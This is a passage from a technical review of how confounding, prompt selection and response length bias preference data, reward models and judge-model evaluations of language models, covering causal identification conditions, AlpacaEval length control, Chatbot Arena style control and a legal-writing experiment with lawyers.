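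Individual workers also had room to follow their own ideas. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes a similar exercise that encouraged participants to choose topics within their own risk tolerance. Somebody who is hard to shock may choose more extreme topics and also judge the answers more leniently, though the claim about leniency is a guess. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of HH-RLHF, found that the workers had no clear guidelines on what counted as harmless. Most of them took harm to mean something racist, violent or illegal. Some prompts in the harmlessness part were not provocative, such as a question about whether time flows only forward.

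Demographic background has a weaker effect on prompts than instructions do. Kirk and colleagues, whose participants chose their own topics, tested whether age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted which of 22 topics a person raised. About 11% of the associations were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. Older people talked more about elections and travel, and people born in the United States asked more about abortion than people from any other region. But when the researchers grouped very similar prompts, 84% of the groups were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw. They also warn that topic can distort comparisons between models. One model did well on controversial topics and poorly when participants could ask about anything, and another did the opposite.

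### Three conditions for a causal reading

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use the language of potential outcomes, which statisticians use for medical trials. Each rater has a verdict, L(x; y, y′), on every comparison the rater might have seen. It is 1 if the rater would prefer answer y to answer y′ for prompt x, and 0 otherwise. The data include this verdict only for the comparison (X, Y, Y′) that the rater saw. A developer wants the average verdict over all raters, E[L(x; y, y′)], but has only the average among those who saw the comparison, E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′]. The two averages are equal under three conditions.

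| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | L = L(X; Y, Y′) | The recorded choice is the verdict that this rater would give on this comparison |
| No unobserved confounding | L(x; y, y′) ⊥ (X, Y, Y′) | Which comparison a rater sees is independent of how the rater would judge any comparison |
| Overlap (positivity) | 0 < P(X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′) < 1 | Every comparison has some chance of appearing |

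The proof starts with overlap, which ensures that some raters saw the comparison. Without confounding, those raters would judge it, on average, as all raters would. By consistency, their recorded choices are those judgements, so the share of them who chose an answer is the share of all raters who would prefer it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, applying the inverse of σ to that share gives the difference between the two answers' scores. In the jargon example, the company observed 70% instead of 55% because of confounding.

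If the developer has recorded C, weaker versions of the conditions are enough. Independence only has to hold among raters with the same C, but overlap must hold for each kind of rater separately: 0 < P(X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′ | C = c) < 1. With a record of who was an expert, the company could have recovered 55%, but only because 100 laypeople's comparisons also involved jargon. If no layperson had asked a technical question, the record would not have helped. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that these conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, and that when one fails, data from several different settings can sometimes make up for it.

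The average over all raters may be the wrong target. If experts will ask 80% of the technical questions once the product is in use, then 70% correctly predicts how often the people who ask them will like the jargon. The estimate becomes misleading if the mix of people asking these questions changes, or if the reward model also gives jargon higher scores on prompts that laypeople write. Reward models constantly score prompts that no rater has seen, so this kind of generalization is part of their normal use.

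### From whole texts to features

Overlap is hopeless if it has to hold for whole texts. Prompts rarely recur word for word, and often no more than one person judges a given pair. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited set of latent features captures everything about a text that affects its reward. "Latent" means that nobody has labelled these features in the data. Some depend on the prompt alone, such as its topic or the type of task, and they write these as Z^X. Others also depend on the answer, such as correctness, length or style, and these are Z^T. The assumption, which they call latent sufficiency, is that

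R(x, y) = R(z^X, z^T)

so two texts with the same features earn the same reward from a given rater. Overlap then has to hold only for combinations of features:

0 < P(Z^X = z^X, Z^T = z^T, Z′^T = z′^T) < 1

A reward model can judge a new answer from old ones that share its features. The prompt's features would cancel out when two answers are compared if they only added the same amount to both rewards, but they usually affect the two rewards differently. For instance, the best length for a summary differs from the best length for a story.

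Even this weaker condition can fail. Questions about work tend to receive formal answers, so the data may contain few informal answers to such questions. Similarly, complete answers are rarely short. If two features always occur together, no amount of data can separate their effects. The set of features must also include every one that matters, because omitting one distorts the estimated effects of the rest. In practice, the reward model has to learn the features itself, and it may learn a stand-in such as length.

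Missing overlap can also come from the models that write the answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, drew sets of four answers to everyday prompts from each of 21 language models. On average, only 15% of the sets contained an answer that leaned towards traditional rather than secular values. Raters who would prefer such an answer can't show it if they aren't given one. When the researchers instead asked a single model for four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. They then trained models towards particular values on both kinds of set. Models trained on the ordinary sets beat their originals about as often as chance, while those trained on the diverse sets won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. The same judge model picked the preferred answers and graded the results, so this shows that the values became learnable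 but doesn't show that people liked the outcome.

### Truthfulness and instruction-following

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment with UltraFeedback tests overlap in isolation, because a fixed rule determined every choice, so no rater's purpose could interfere. They built four training sets of 15,000 comparisons each, varying how strongly an answer's advantage in truthfulness correlated with its advantage in instruction-following. The reward models received only the choices and the texts as processed by an existing language model, Llama 3 8B.

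| Correlation in training | Expected share of pairs in conflict | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A pair is in conflict if one answer is more truthful and the other follows instructions better. Only these pairs show how much weight each quality has relative to the other, because any positive weights rank the remaining pairs correctly. The second column comes from a formula in the paper, 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation. The formula assumes normally distributed differences, so it is only approximate for scores that run from 0 to 5. At a correlation of 0.9, the reward model can learn the relative weights from only roughly one pair in seven.

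The last column comes from a test of only conflicting pairs, which reverses the correlation to −0.8. This test is harder for any reward model because the two qualities partly cancel out, leaving a smaller difference in reward. That probably explains why the two tests differ by five points even when the training data has no correlation. A correlation of 0.9 is extreme, but the one in the third row is close to the 0.63 found across UltraFeedback.

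### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's second experiment adds the confounder, using an extended version of HH-RLHF. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels for the missing combinations of prompt and objective, such as which answer to a provocation is more helpful. These labels made it possible to vary ρ, the share of comparisons in which the prompt type matches the rater's objective. At ρ = 1 the data have the structure of the original, while at ρ = 0.5 the prompt type is unrelated to the objective, as it would be if prompts were randomly assigned. Each training set held 30,000 comparisons, half for each objective.

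They compared three reward models, all of which received the objective c but not the prompt type. The *Base* model takes c as one more input beside the text. The *Multihead* model first turns the text into features with a shared network g, then scores them with a separate output network for each objective:

r(x, y, c) = f_c(g(x, y))

The *Adversarial* model adds a network h that tries to guess the objective from the features. Training pits the networks against each other over the quantity

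L_R − λ L_adv

where L_R is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, L_adv is the error of h's guesses, and λ (set to 1) balances the two. The network h adjusts itself to make this quantity large, which means guessing well. The other networks make it small, which means predicting preferences well while leaving h nothing to guess from. Prompt type and objective go together in the training data, so features that hide the objective should also hide the prompt type. The output networks then can't use prompt type as a shortcut.

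| ρ | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Adversarial, matched | Adversarial, same mix as training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% | 65.0% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 67.6% | 66.0% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% | 67.5% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% | 68.4% |

At ρ = 1, all three models score just below 55% on mismatched examples, where chance is 50%. Their training data contained no judgements of helpfulness on a provocation, or of harmlessness on a request for help. The Adversarial model, the best of the three at every other value of ρ, scores lowest here, so a better model design evidently can't replace the missing comparisons. Including some of them may not be enough either. At ρ = 0.9, the Base model trained on about 3,000 mismatched examples and classified 73.7% of them correctly, but only 55.9%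 of new ones.

The last column, a weighted average of the two before it, gives the accuracy a developer would measure on a held-out test from the same source as the training data. It rises from 65.0% to 68.4% as ρ increases, while accuracy on mismatched examples falls by ten points. The same happens with the other two models. A developer who picked a data set by held-out accuracy would pick the most confounded one.

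The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. Every mismatched comparison has a synthetic label, while the matched ones keep their original human labels, so the mismatched test changes the source of the labels as well as the combination of prompt and objective. A model trained at ρ = 0.5 was trained on thousands of synthetic labels and may have learned their quirks, whereas one trained at ρ = 1 had none in its training data. This difference in training could account for some of the ten points. Comparisons between the three designs at the same ρ don't have this problem, since all three trained on the same labels.

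A larger limitation is that the experiment's data included the objective. Without it, a developer could not build the separate output networks or train the adversary. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that in real data the objective is usually not directly observable. Their results show that confounding is harmful even when the confounder is recorded, but they do not offer a solution for when it is missing. A reward model can still infer the likely objective from the prompt, and this will work well on data from the same source. But the model will then apply the standard of a worker trying to provoke the chatbot to anyone who writes a similar prompt, such as a nurse asking which dose of a drug is lethal.

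### Assigning prompts at random

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call randomised experiments, in which a representative group of people judge randomly assigned prompts and answers, the gold standard. Zhang and colleagues ran a survey of this kind with 15,000 people in five countries. Each participant saw 20 prompts drawn at random from a list of 60, and each prompt had the same four answers for everyone. A participant's background therefore could not influence which prompts they saw. But participants were judging answers to questions that the researchers had chosen and that, in most cases, they had no personal reason to ask.

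*Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners* (Chouldechova and Mease, 2013) tested whether people judge search results more reliably for their own queries than for other people's. Paid raters submitted queries from their own search histories, then compared two lists of results for each query, including queries from other raters, without being reminded which were theirs. In five experiments, one list was known to be better on average. Raters picked the better list more reliably for their own queries, but the difference was statistically significant in only three of the five. In one experiment, it took 24 owners to establish which list was better, compared with 43 non-owners. In another, owners had no advantage.

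If strangers' judgements were merely noisier, a developer could compensate by hiring more raters. *Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) gives some support to this view. Participants talked with four chatbots and rated their conversations, and new raters then judged the 1,920 transcripts. The two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.32 for individual conversations but at 0.97 when averaged for each chatbot, so much of the noise cancelled out. Even so, the strangers' ratings clearly set only one chatbot apart from the others.

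But strangers may also judge by different criteria, and adding raters would not correct that. Chouldechova and Mease's sixth experiment tested a real change to Google's ranking method. Strangers disliked the change, while the people who had written the queries were roughly neutral, and the query writers' ratings agreed better with data from live traffic. The researchers published no details of the change, so this is weak evidence.

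Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, tested whether background information could bring strangers closer to the asker's position. For questions such as whether coffee is good for you, they had language models invent details about the asker, such as having high blood pressure. Raters who received these details mentioned style and other surface qualities about five to seven percentage points less often when explaining their choices. On a sample of 100 questions, human raters without any context preferred Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to OpenAI's GPT-4o by 49% to 40%. When both the raters and the models received the context, raters preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. Giving the context to the raters alone did not change which model they preferred, so the reversal came largely from the models' new answers. Language models used as judges, however, switched to GPT-4o when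 only they received the context.

The person who wrote a prompt isn't always the better judge of the answer. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), people solved crosswords with help from several language models. They clearly preferred one model, but it significantly improved their accuracy on only one of five puzzles. On another puzzle they did worse with it, perhaps because it gave wrong answers fluently and confidently.

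A developer can have raters judge answers both to preset prompts and to prompts they wrote themselves, as Zhang and colleagues did for the data set they released. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. A researcher could compare how much the same raters valued a feature in each setting. A difference would be a warning sign, though it could also arise because people understand their own questions better.

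Prompts can't be randomly assigned in records of ordinary use, where people write their own and also decide whether to leave feedback. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats an action such as copying an answer as the result of both liking it and being inclined to act. Someone who likes an answer but closes the window without acting leaves the same record as someone who disliked it. The bias from this missing feedback is separate from the bias in the prompts, and correcting one would leave the other in place.

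### Asking raters for their reasons

If raters have to write their own prompts, a developer can try to record C by asking them about it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest having raters explain their choices, or inferring their objectives from demographics and past behaviour. They would use the explanations mainly as hints about which features of an answer matter.

A purpose stated before the answers appear can serve as C in the conditions above, because the answers can't have influenced it. An explanation given after the choice may partly reflect the answers the rater saw, so adjusting for it could introduce a new bias. Asking once, at sign-up, is probably too early. Kirk and colleagues asked participants at the start which qualities mattered to them in a chatbot, and after each conversation why they had chosen a particular model. The two sets of replies correlated only weakly.

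*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives a reason to record the standard behind each comparison. In early experiments, its developers found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on irrelevant cues such as text format. Writing down the intended preference for each pair beforehand improved the labels from language models and helped the developers avoid such conflicts. However, a specification written by somebody else may not match what the rater had in mind.

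*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the benefit of adding raters' reasons to reward model training. Three people compared recordings of the resulting agents' behaviour without knowing which method had produced them. Adding reasons raised an agent's win rate from 33% to 65% at one setting and from 23% to 67% at another. But a version that used only preferences and a regularisation term, which discourages overfitting, won 68% and 82% of comparisons, and adding reasons to it brought no further gain (67% and 80%). The experiment did not vary whether the raters' purposes influenced what they saw, so it does not show whether reasons would help against confounding.

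## Response length and style

Preference data rarely record a rater's purpose or background, but anyone with the text of an answer can measure its length. Longer answers tend to win comparisons, but the data don't show why. The reason determines whether a model that wins by writing more has learned anything its developers wanted to teach.

### Three readings of one correlation

Length may bias the judge (*length → verdict*). A rater or a judge model takes a long answer as a sign of care and prefers it even when the extra words don't help the reader.

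Alternatively, a longer answer may have room for more useful content, such as facts, exceptions and examples, which the judge rewards (*length → useful content → verdict*). In that case, length mediates a real improvement.

Length and quality may also both result from an unmeasured cause, such as effort (*length ← effort → quality → verdict*). A model that works through a problem step by step writes more and is also more often right. Task difficulty can have a similar effect if hard questions get long answers from models that can handle them and short answers from models that can't.

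A table of win rates by length fits all three accounts, and all three may be partly true. They differ in what would happen if someone changed an answer's length. If judges are biased toward length, padding an answer with empty sentences would help it win. If longer answers win because they contain more useful content, padding would not help but adding relevant facts would. If the effort put into an answer explains both its length and its quality, changing the length alone would not affect how often it wins.

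These explanations also call for different remedies. If the preference for longer responses is a bias, an evaluator should remove the effect of length. If longer responses contain more useful content, removing that effect would penalise the more informative model. If effort drives length, removing the effect of length would also remove some of the credit for effort.

### Evidence that longer answers win

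Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that reward model scores correlated strongly with answer length on three data sets. The first contained human choices between answers to open-ended questions, the second contained upvotes on a technical forum, and the third contained conversations in which a program had generated a better and a worse answer by design. Shen and colleagues (2023) found the same correlation when they scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on HH-RLHF. They argued that this contradicts what people want, because length alone should not determine how helpful an answer is. But a strong correlation doesn't show that length alone determines the score, and their own causal diagram allows length and content to share a cause.

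Judge models still tend to choose longer responses. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judge models compared summaries of 200 articles. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, although winners averaged only 13 or 14 words longer than losers.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that compares judge models with human raters, comes closer to isolating a bias. When raters called a comparison a tie and the judge model didn't, the judge model picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. If the raters were right that neither answer was better, the judge models were rewarding length itself, though raters may also have overlooked small differences. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 points more than the raters did, while the small open model Qwen2.5-7B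 favoured them 1.9 points less. The raters also favoured longer answers in some cases. In Hindi, they preferred the longer answer 85.6% of the time when judging relevance.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the task. *DeepRepoQA* (2026) compared human and model scores for answers to questions about software code. Model scores rose slightly relative to human scores as answers got longer, but length accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the gap. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) found that, for advice to academics on Reddit, people generally preferred concise, informal replies, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1, acting as a judge, preferred longer, more formal ones. On the Reddit data, which also included legal advice, GPT-5.1 agreed with people only about 30% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. On general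 chatbot conversations, models and people agreed about 70% of the time. A judge model that matches raters well on one kind of prompt can therefore be systematically wrong on another.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known attempt to remove the effect of length was made in 2024 for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. A judge model compares each answer from the model being tested with one from a fixed baseline model. Both the judge and the baseline were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The benchmark's designers originally left length uncontrolled because human raters showed similar biases. But once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit the judge's bias toward longer answers more than they could have exploited that of human raters.

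Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(m beats b on x) = σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh((len(z_m) − len(z_b)) / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) γ_x )

Here m is the model under test, b the baseline, x the instruction, and z_m and z_b the two answers. The expression has three terms:

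- The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the general advantage of one model over the other.
- The length term depends on the difference in length, divided by its standard deviation s. The function tanh flattens out for large values, so the thousandth extra word counts for less than the first. The coefficient φ measures how much length matters in comparisons between these two models.
- The instruction term lets the advantage vary with the instruction. γ_x describes how difficult x is for the baseline, and the ψ coefficients describe how each model's results depend on that difficulty.

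The length-controlled win rate comes from setting the length term to zero and averaging the remaining prediction over all instructions. In an invented example, a model has a general disadvantage of −0.4, a length coefficient of 1, an instruction term of zero, and answers that are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is tanh(1) = 0.76, so the predicted win rate is σ(0.36), or 59%. Without the length term, it is σ(−0.4), or 40%, which puts the model behind the baseline.

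The formula keeps two useful properties of an ordinary win rate. A model compared with itself scores 50%, and swapping the two models turns a win rate of 59% into 41%. Simpler corrections, such as dividing the win rate by length, mostly lack these properties.

Dubois and colleagues tested the method by telling models either to be as concise as possible while giving all the necessary information, or to answer with as much detail as possible. The table shows win rates in per cent.

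| Model | Raw: standard | Raw: concise | Raw: verbose | Controlled: standard | Controlled: concise | Controlled: verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 50.0 | 22.9 | 64.3 | 50.0 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 15.8 | 9.4 | 23.2 | 30.2 | 21.6 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 25.3 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 18.3 | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.7 | 23.0 | 23.2 |

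One sentence in the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%. After adjusting for length, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The instruction's effect nearly vanished for Mixtral, but Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points from being verbose, compared with 15 before. Either the regression fitted Claude's answers badly, or the verbose answers were better in ways that word count doesn't capture. Asking for detail changes an answer's content as well as its length, so a perfect evaluation needn't give all three versions the same score.

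The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places on the leaderboard. Closed models, which often wrote shorter answers, generally gained. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most, which Dubois and colleagues consider consistent with the models' developers having exploited the judge's bias.

They also compared the rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A resampling test gave a p-value of 0.07 for the increase, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

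### What the adjusted figure measures

Length is a mediator in AlpacaEval, as jargon was when the company compared its new model with its old one. Dubois and colleagues call length an undesirable mediator and aim to estimate a direct effect. Their adjusted figure therefore excludes whatever a model gains by writing more, whether the extra words are padding or substance, although a user who receives the full-length answer experiences the total effect.

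Even the direct effect is hard to estimate if effort influences both length and quality. Suppose two models reason equally well, and each writes out its reasoning on a random half of the prompts. The judge prefers an answer with reasoning and is otherwise indifferent, so each model wins half the time. Reasoning adds 200 words to a 200-word answer, and one of the models also adds 200 words of pleasantries to every answer. The two answers are then equally long only when the terse model has written out its reasoning and the wordy one hasn't, so the wordy model loses every equal-length comparison. An analyst who compared the models at equal length would conclude that the wordy one was far worse, even though the judge ignores length and the models reason equally well.

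The regression's instruction term helps account for prompt difficulty, but not for effort that varies between answers. Removing the effect of a mediator requires data on the common causes of the mediator and the outcome, and the benchmark doesn't record those causes.

Overlap can also fail. If a model nearly always writes more than the baseline, few comparisons are at equal length, and the adjusted win rate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Dubois and colleagues showed this with a deliberate attack. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but because the only answers of normal length were excellent, the regression predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal lengths. A penalty on large length coefficients reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.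 A common alternative, which averages the win rate for longer answers with the win rate for shorter ones, was far more vulnerable and gained 40.8 points from the same attack.

The agreement with Chatbot Arena is weak evidence that the adjustment isolates quality, because Arena's voters may also prefer longer responses. Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" and concede that internet users may focus on surface features. The higher correlation after adjustment suggests that the judge model favoured length more than the voters did, but it can't show whether any preference the voters had for length was justified.

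*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) checked the adjusted figures directly against human judgments. Both human raters and the judge model compared GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers with those it gave under different instructions.

| Instruction to the model | Human raters | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
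| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw win rates were within about five points of the human ones, while the adjusted rates were off by up to 24 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that length matters to people and that correcting for it afterwards is unreliable. But the adjusted rate isn't meant to predict how people choose between answers of different lengths, so the mismatch doesn't prove that the adjustment fails at its purpose. The result does show that human raters and the judge model responded to these instructions in much the same way. If that response is a bias, people share it, so comparing the judge with human raters would not reveal it.

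This result is consistent with the higher correlation that Dubois and colleagues found. When a single model has to be concise, it probably drops useful content. Differences in length between separately trained models may be due more to padding that some of them learned in training.

### Style control on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena soon adjusted its own rankings. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site, published the first results in August of that year. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method. An ordinary Arena ranking fits a Bradley–Terry model in which each language model has one strength, β. Style control adds terms for the difference in style between the two answers:

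P(A beats B) = σ( β_A − β_B + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + γ₃d₃ + γ₄d₄ )

The four differences concern length and the number of headings, bold phrases and lists. For length,

d₁ = (len(A) − len(B)) / (len(A) + len(B))

so a gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). In AlpacaEval, each model has its own length coefficient. Here all models share the same four γ coefficients, which assumes that a given difference in style is worth the same in a poem as in a proof.

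Length was the dominant factor, and formatting mattered much less. The adjustment moved two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first.

Li and colleagues describe their analysis as observational and note that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. Their example of a possible unmeasured cause is a step-by-step explanation in answer to a reasoning question, which could make the answer both longer and better. This is the effort account of length, and if it holds, the adjustment would remove credit that the longer answer deserves. They planned randomised trials of length and formatting to address the problem.

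LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the site's list of features to include the number of emojis and the answer's emotional tone, rated on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. A separate public ranking, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. Somebody has to suspect each feature and measure it before a ranking can adjust for it, so none of these adjustments covers a cause such as effort, for which nobody has a measure.

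The site, now called Arena, doesn't apply style control everywhere. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), its ranking of models that search the web has not adjusted for style by default since August 2025, because style affected votes there differently than in ordinary chat. Arena still publishes a style-controlled table for text. In *Text style control is out of sync*, the forum user andreferretti pointed out that the downloadable version lacked a recent model, and the site's staff added it by hand.

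Arena had been turning 10% of its one-to-one chats into contests between two randomly chosen models partway through the conversation, and in May 2026 it began to count the votes from these contests. Voters favoured the model on the left of the screen and models made by the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term for each effect to its Bradley–Terry model.

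Statistically, these terms work like the one for length, but they are easier to justify. Appearing on the left doesn't make an answer more useful to its reader, so removing that effect loses nothing. The case for removing the advantage of a familiar company is less clear. The new model may fit the conversation better, or the user may have originally chosen that company's model because of a taste that also affects the vote. That taste would then be a hidden common cause, and the new term uses the company's name as a proxy for it.

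### Information instead of words

Changing the answers on purpose gives better evidence about why length matters than these adjustments, which take the answers as they are. Hu and colleagues did this to test whether judges respond to the information in an answer rather than to length itself. They split an answer's quality into two parts. "Desirability" covers properties such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and by definition doesn't depend on length. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, and it usually grows with length. They estimate it by the answer's conditional entropy (roughly, how much of the text somebody who knows the prompt couldn't predict).

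In their simplest test, the researchers pasted the same answer three times in a row. This tripled the length without adding information, and the tripled answer lost to the original more often than it won. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also lost. Asking GPT-4 Turbo for more detail, with no other change to its instructions, raised both information mass and win rate, while asking it to be concise lowered both.

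The judge was therefore not simply counting words. But an answer that repeats itself three times has an obvious defect, which could outweigh a modest bias towards length. Fluent padding is harder to spot. In one of Hu and colleagues' own examples, which asked whether a tweet was offensive, the judge model chose a very long answer, while people chose a short one. The division into information and desirability is also hard to refute, because a longer answer's win can be attributed to its information and its loss to its desirability.

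Hu and colleagues then built a version of the benchmark that matches lengths in advance. GPT-4 Turbo wrote reference answers in five length ranges, from under 200 words to between 800 and 1,000, and each test answer was compared with a reference from its own range. The judge's win rates came within 1.2 points of those from human raters. With human raters, concise answers won 29.6% of comparisons, up from 10.8% against the ordinary reference answers.

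The apparent benefit of preference training also shrank when response lengths were matched. The researchers tested the open model Tülu 2 before and after direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. The largest version gained 8.3 points on the original benchmark and 7.0 with matched lengths. The smallest gained 4.7 and 3.2. The two benchmarks use different reference answers, so the gains aren't strictly comparable. Most of the improvement remained with matched lengths, but some of the original gain seems to have come from longer responses.

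Other evidence suggests that training makes answers somewhat longer than their quality requires. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave a bonus during training to shorter answers that had scored well for quality. Output was about 30% shorter than with ordinary training, while the gain in benchmark scores was 98.4% to 102.0% as large. These lengths include the models' preliminary reasoning as well as their final answers, so some of the reduction may have come from text that users wouldn't read. Correcting for length indiscriminately is riskier. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which two ways of removing length's influence on reward models more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where raters preferred the longer answer.

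Judges that favor informative answers may still be failing to check whether those answers are correct. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examined judge models that compare answers to questions about images. In 32% of the pairs, the more informative answer was misleading, so the judge had to rely on correctness. Overall accuracy was above 65%, but it fell to only slightly above chance when the researchers rebalanced the data so that such pairs made up half. The models had apparently relied on informativeness instead of checking the image, which worked as long as the more informative answer was usually correct. So even if judges prefer longer answers because they contain more information, that preference may still be a bias.

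### Reversing the lengths of legal documents

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct experiment on length with expert raters. In it, 51 practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, assessed legal work written by Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 tasks, such as drafting a client email or analysing a court order. For each task, the model was instructed to produce "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six dimensions, including analytical depth, precision and completeness.

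The instruction was thus a common cause of quality and length. Excellent documents were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones (median ratio 1.99), and in 99.3% of the comparisons the document of higher intended quality was also longer. The lawyers chose it 66.9% of the time. These data alone cannot show whether they recognised better legal work or just preferred longer documents.

Lawyers chose the better document in 64.0% of the quarter of comparisons with the smallest differences in length (3 to 337 words) and in 65.7% of the quarter with the largest (962 to 3,171 words). Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have responded to which document was longer more than to how much longer it was. If extra words steadily added value, larger differences should have helped more, but long documents may also tire the reader, so the result is inconclusive.

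The researchers then reversed the lengths. They kept each excellent document and had the same model write a new version of the weaker one, with the same quality instructions plus a target length of

T = 2w_E − w_B

where w_E is the length of the excellent document and w_B the original length of the weaker one. If the excellent document had 2,000 words and the intermediate one 1,000, the new intermediate version would have about 3,000. The gap stayed the same size but changed direction. The researchers accepted the first complete version that was within 5% of the target and longer than the excellent document, and adjusted the requested length and tried again when the model missed.

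Twelve of the original lawyers returned and judged the new pairs in random order. The pairs were for tasks and excellent documents they had judged before. The researchers stopped at 300 judgements.

| Comparison | Judgements | Excellent document wins, original lengths | Excellent document wins, reversed lengths | Fall in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 (14.6 to 46.9) |
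| Excellent against good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 (4.3 to 33.8) |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 (11.3 to 41.1) |

When the weaker document was longer, the lawyers chose it more often than the excellent one. The interval for the fall in how often they chose the excellent document is wide because only twelve people took part, but it excludes zero.

Yang and colleagues used a simple model to divide up the original advantage. Let L be the part of the advantage associated with length and Q the part associated with everything else:

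p_before = 0.5 + Q + L
p_after = 0.5 + Q − L

Half the difference between the two win rates is L = 13.3 points, which leaves Q = 7.0 points of the original 20.3-point advantage. About 66% of the advantage is therefore associated with length. The 95% interval for the remaining share is wide, from 5.8% to 56.5%. At equal lengths, the model predicts that the excellent document would win 57.0% of the time.

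The calculation assumes that being longer helps the excellent document as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the rewriting changed nothing else that matters. Yang and colleagues warn that it does not separate a bias towards length from real differences in substance. An intermediate document expanded to three times its original length may contain new analysis, in which case the lawyers had good reason to change their minds. The model may also have filled the space with repetition, which would make the document worse and cause the experiment to understate how much the lawyers favoured length for its own sake. There is no independent measure of the new documents' quality, since "intermediate" describes what the model was asked to produce.

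The benchmark's main finding is that lawyers identify better work more reliably by comparing two documents than by scoring each against a checklist, but much of this apparent advantage may come from length. Comparisons put the documents in the intended order 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for checklist scores, but the predicted figure for comparisons at equal length is 57.0%. This evidence is only suggestive, because the percentages come from different sets of judgements.

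As a judge, Claude Opus 4.8 chose the document of higher intended quality 89.0% of the time, compared with 66.9% for the lawyers. Six of the other seven models tested also beat the lawyers. A program that always picked the longer document would have scored 99.3%. Yang and colleagues report the reversed pairs only for lawyers, so the models' high scores could mean either that they judge legal work better than the lawyers or that they choose the longer text more consistently.

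## Prompts, answer generators and judge models shared by training and testing

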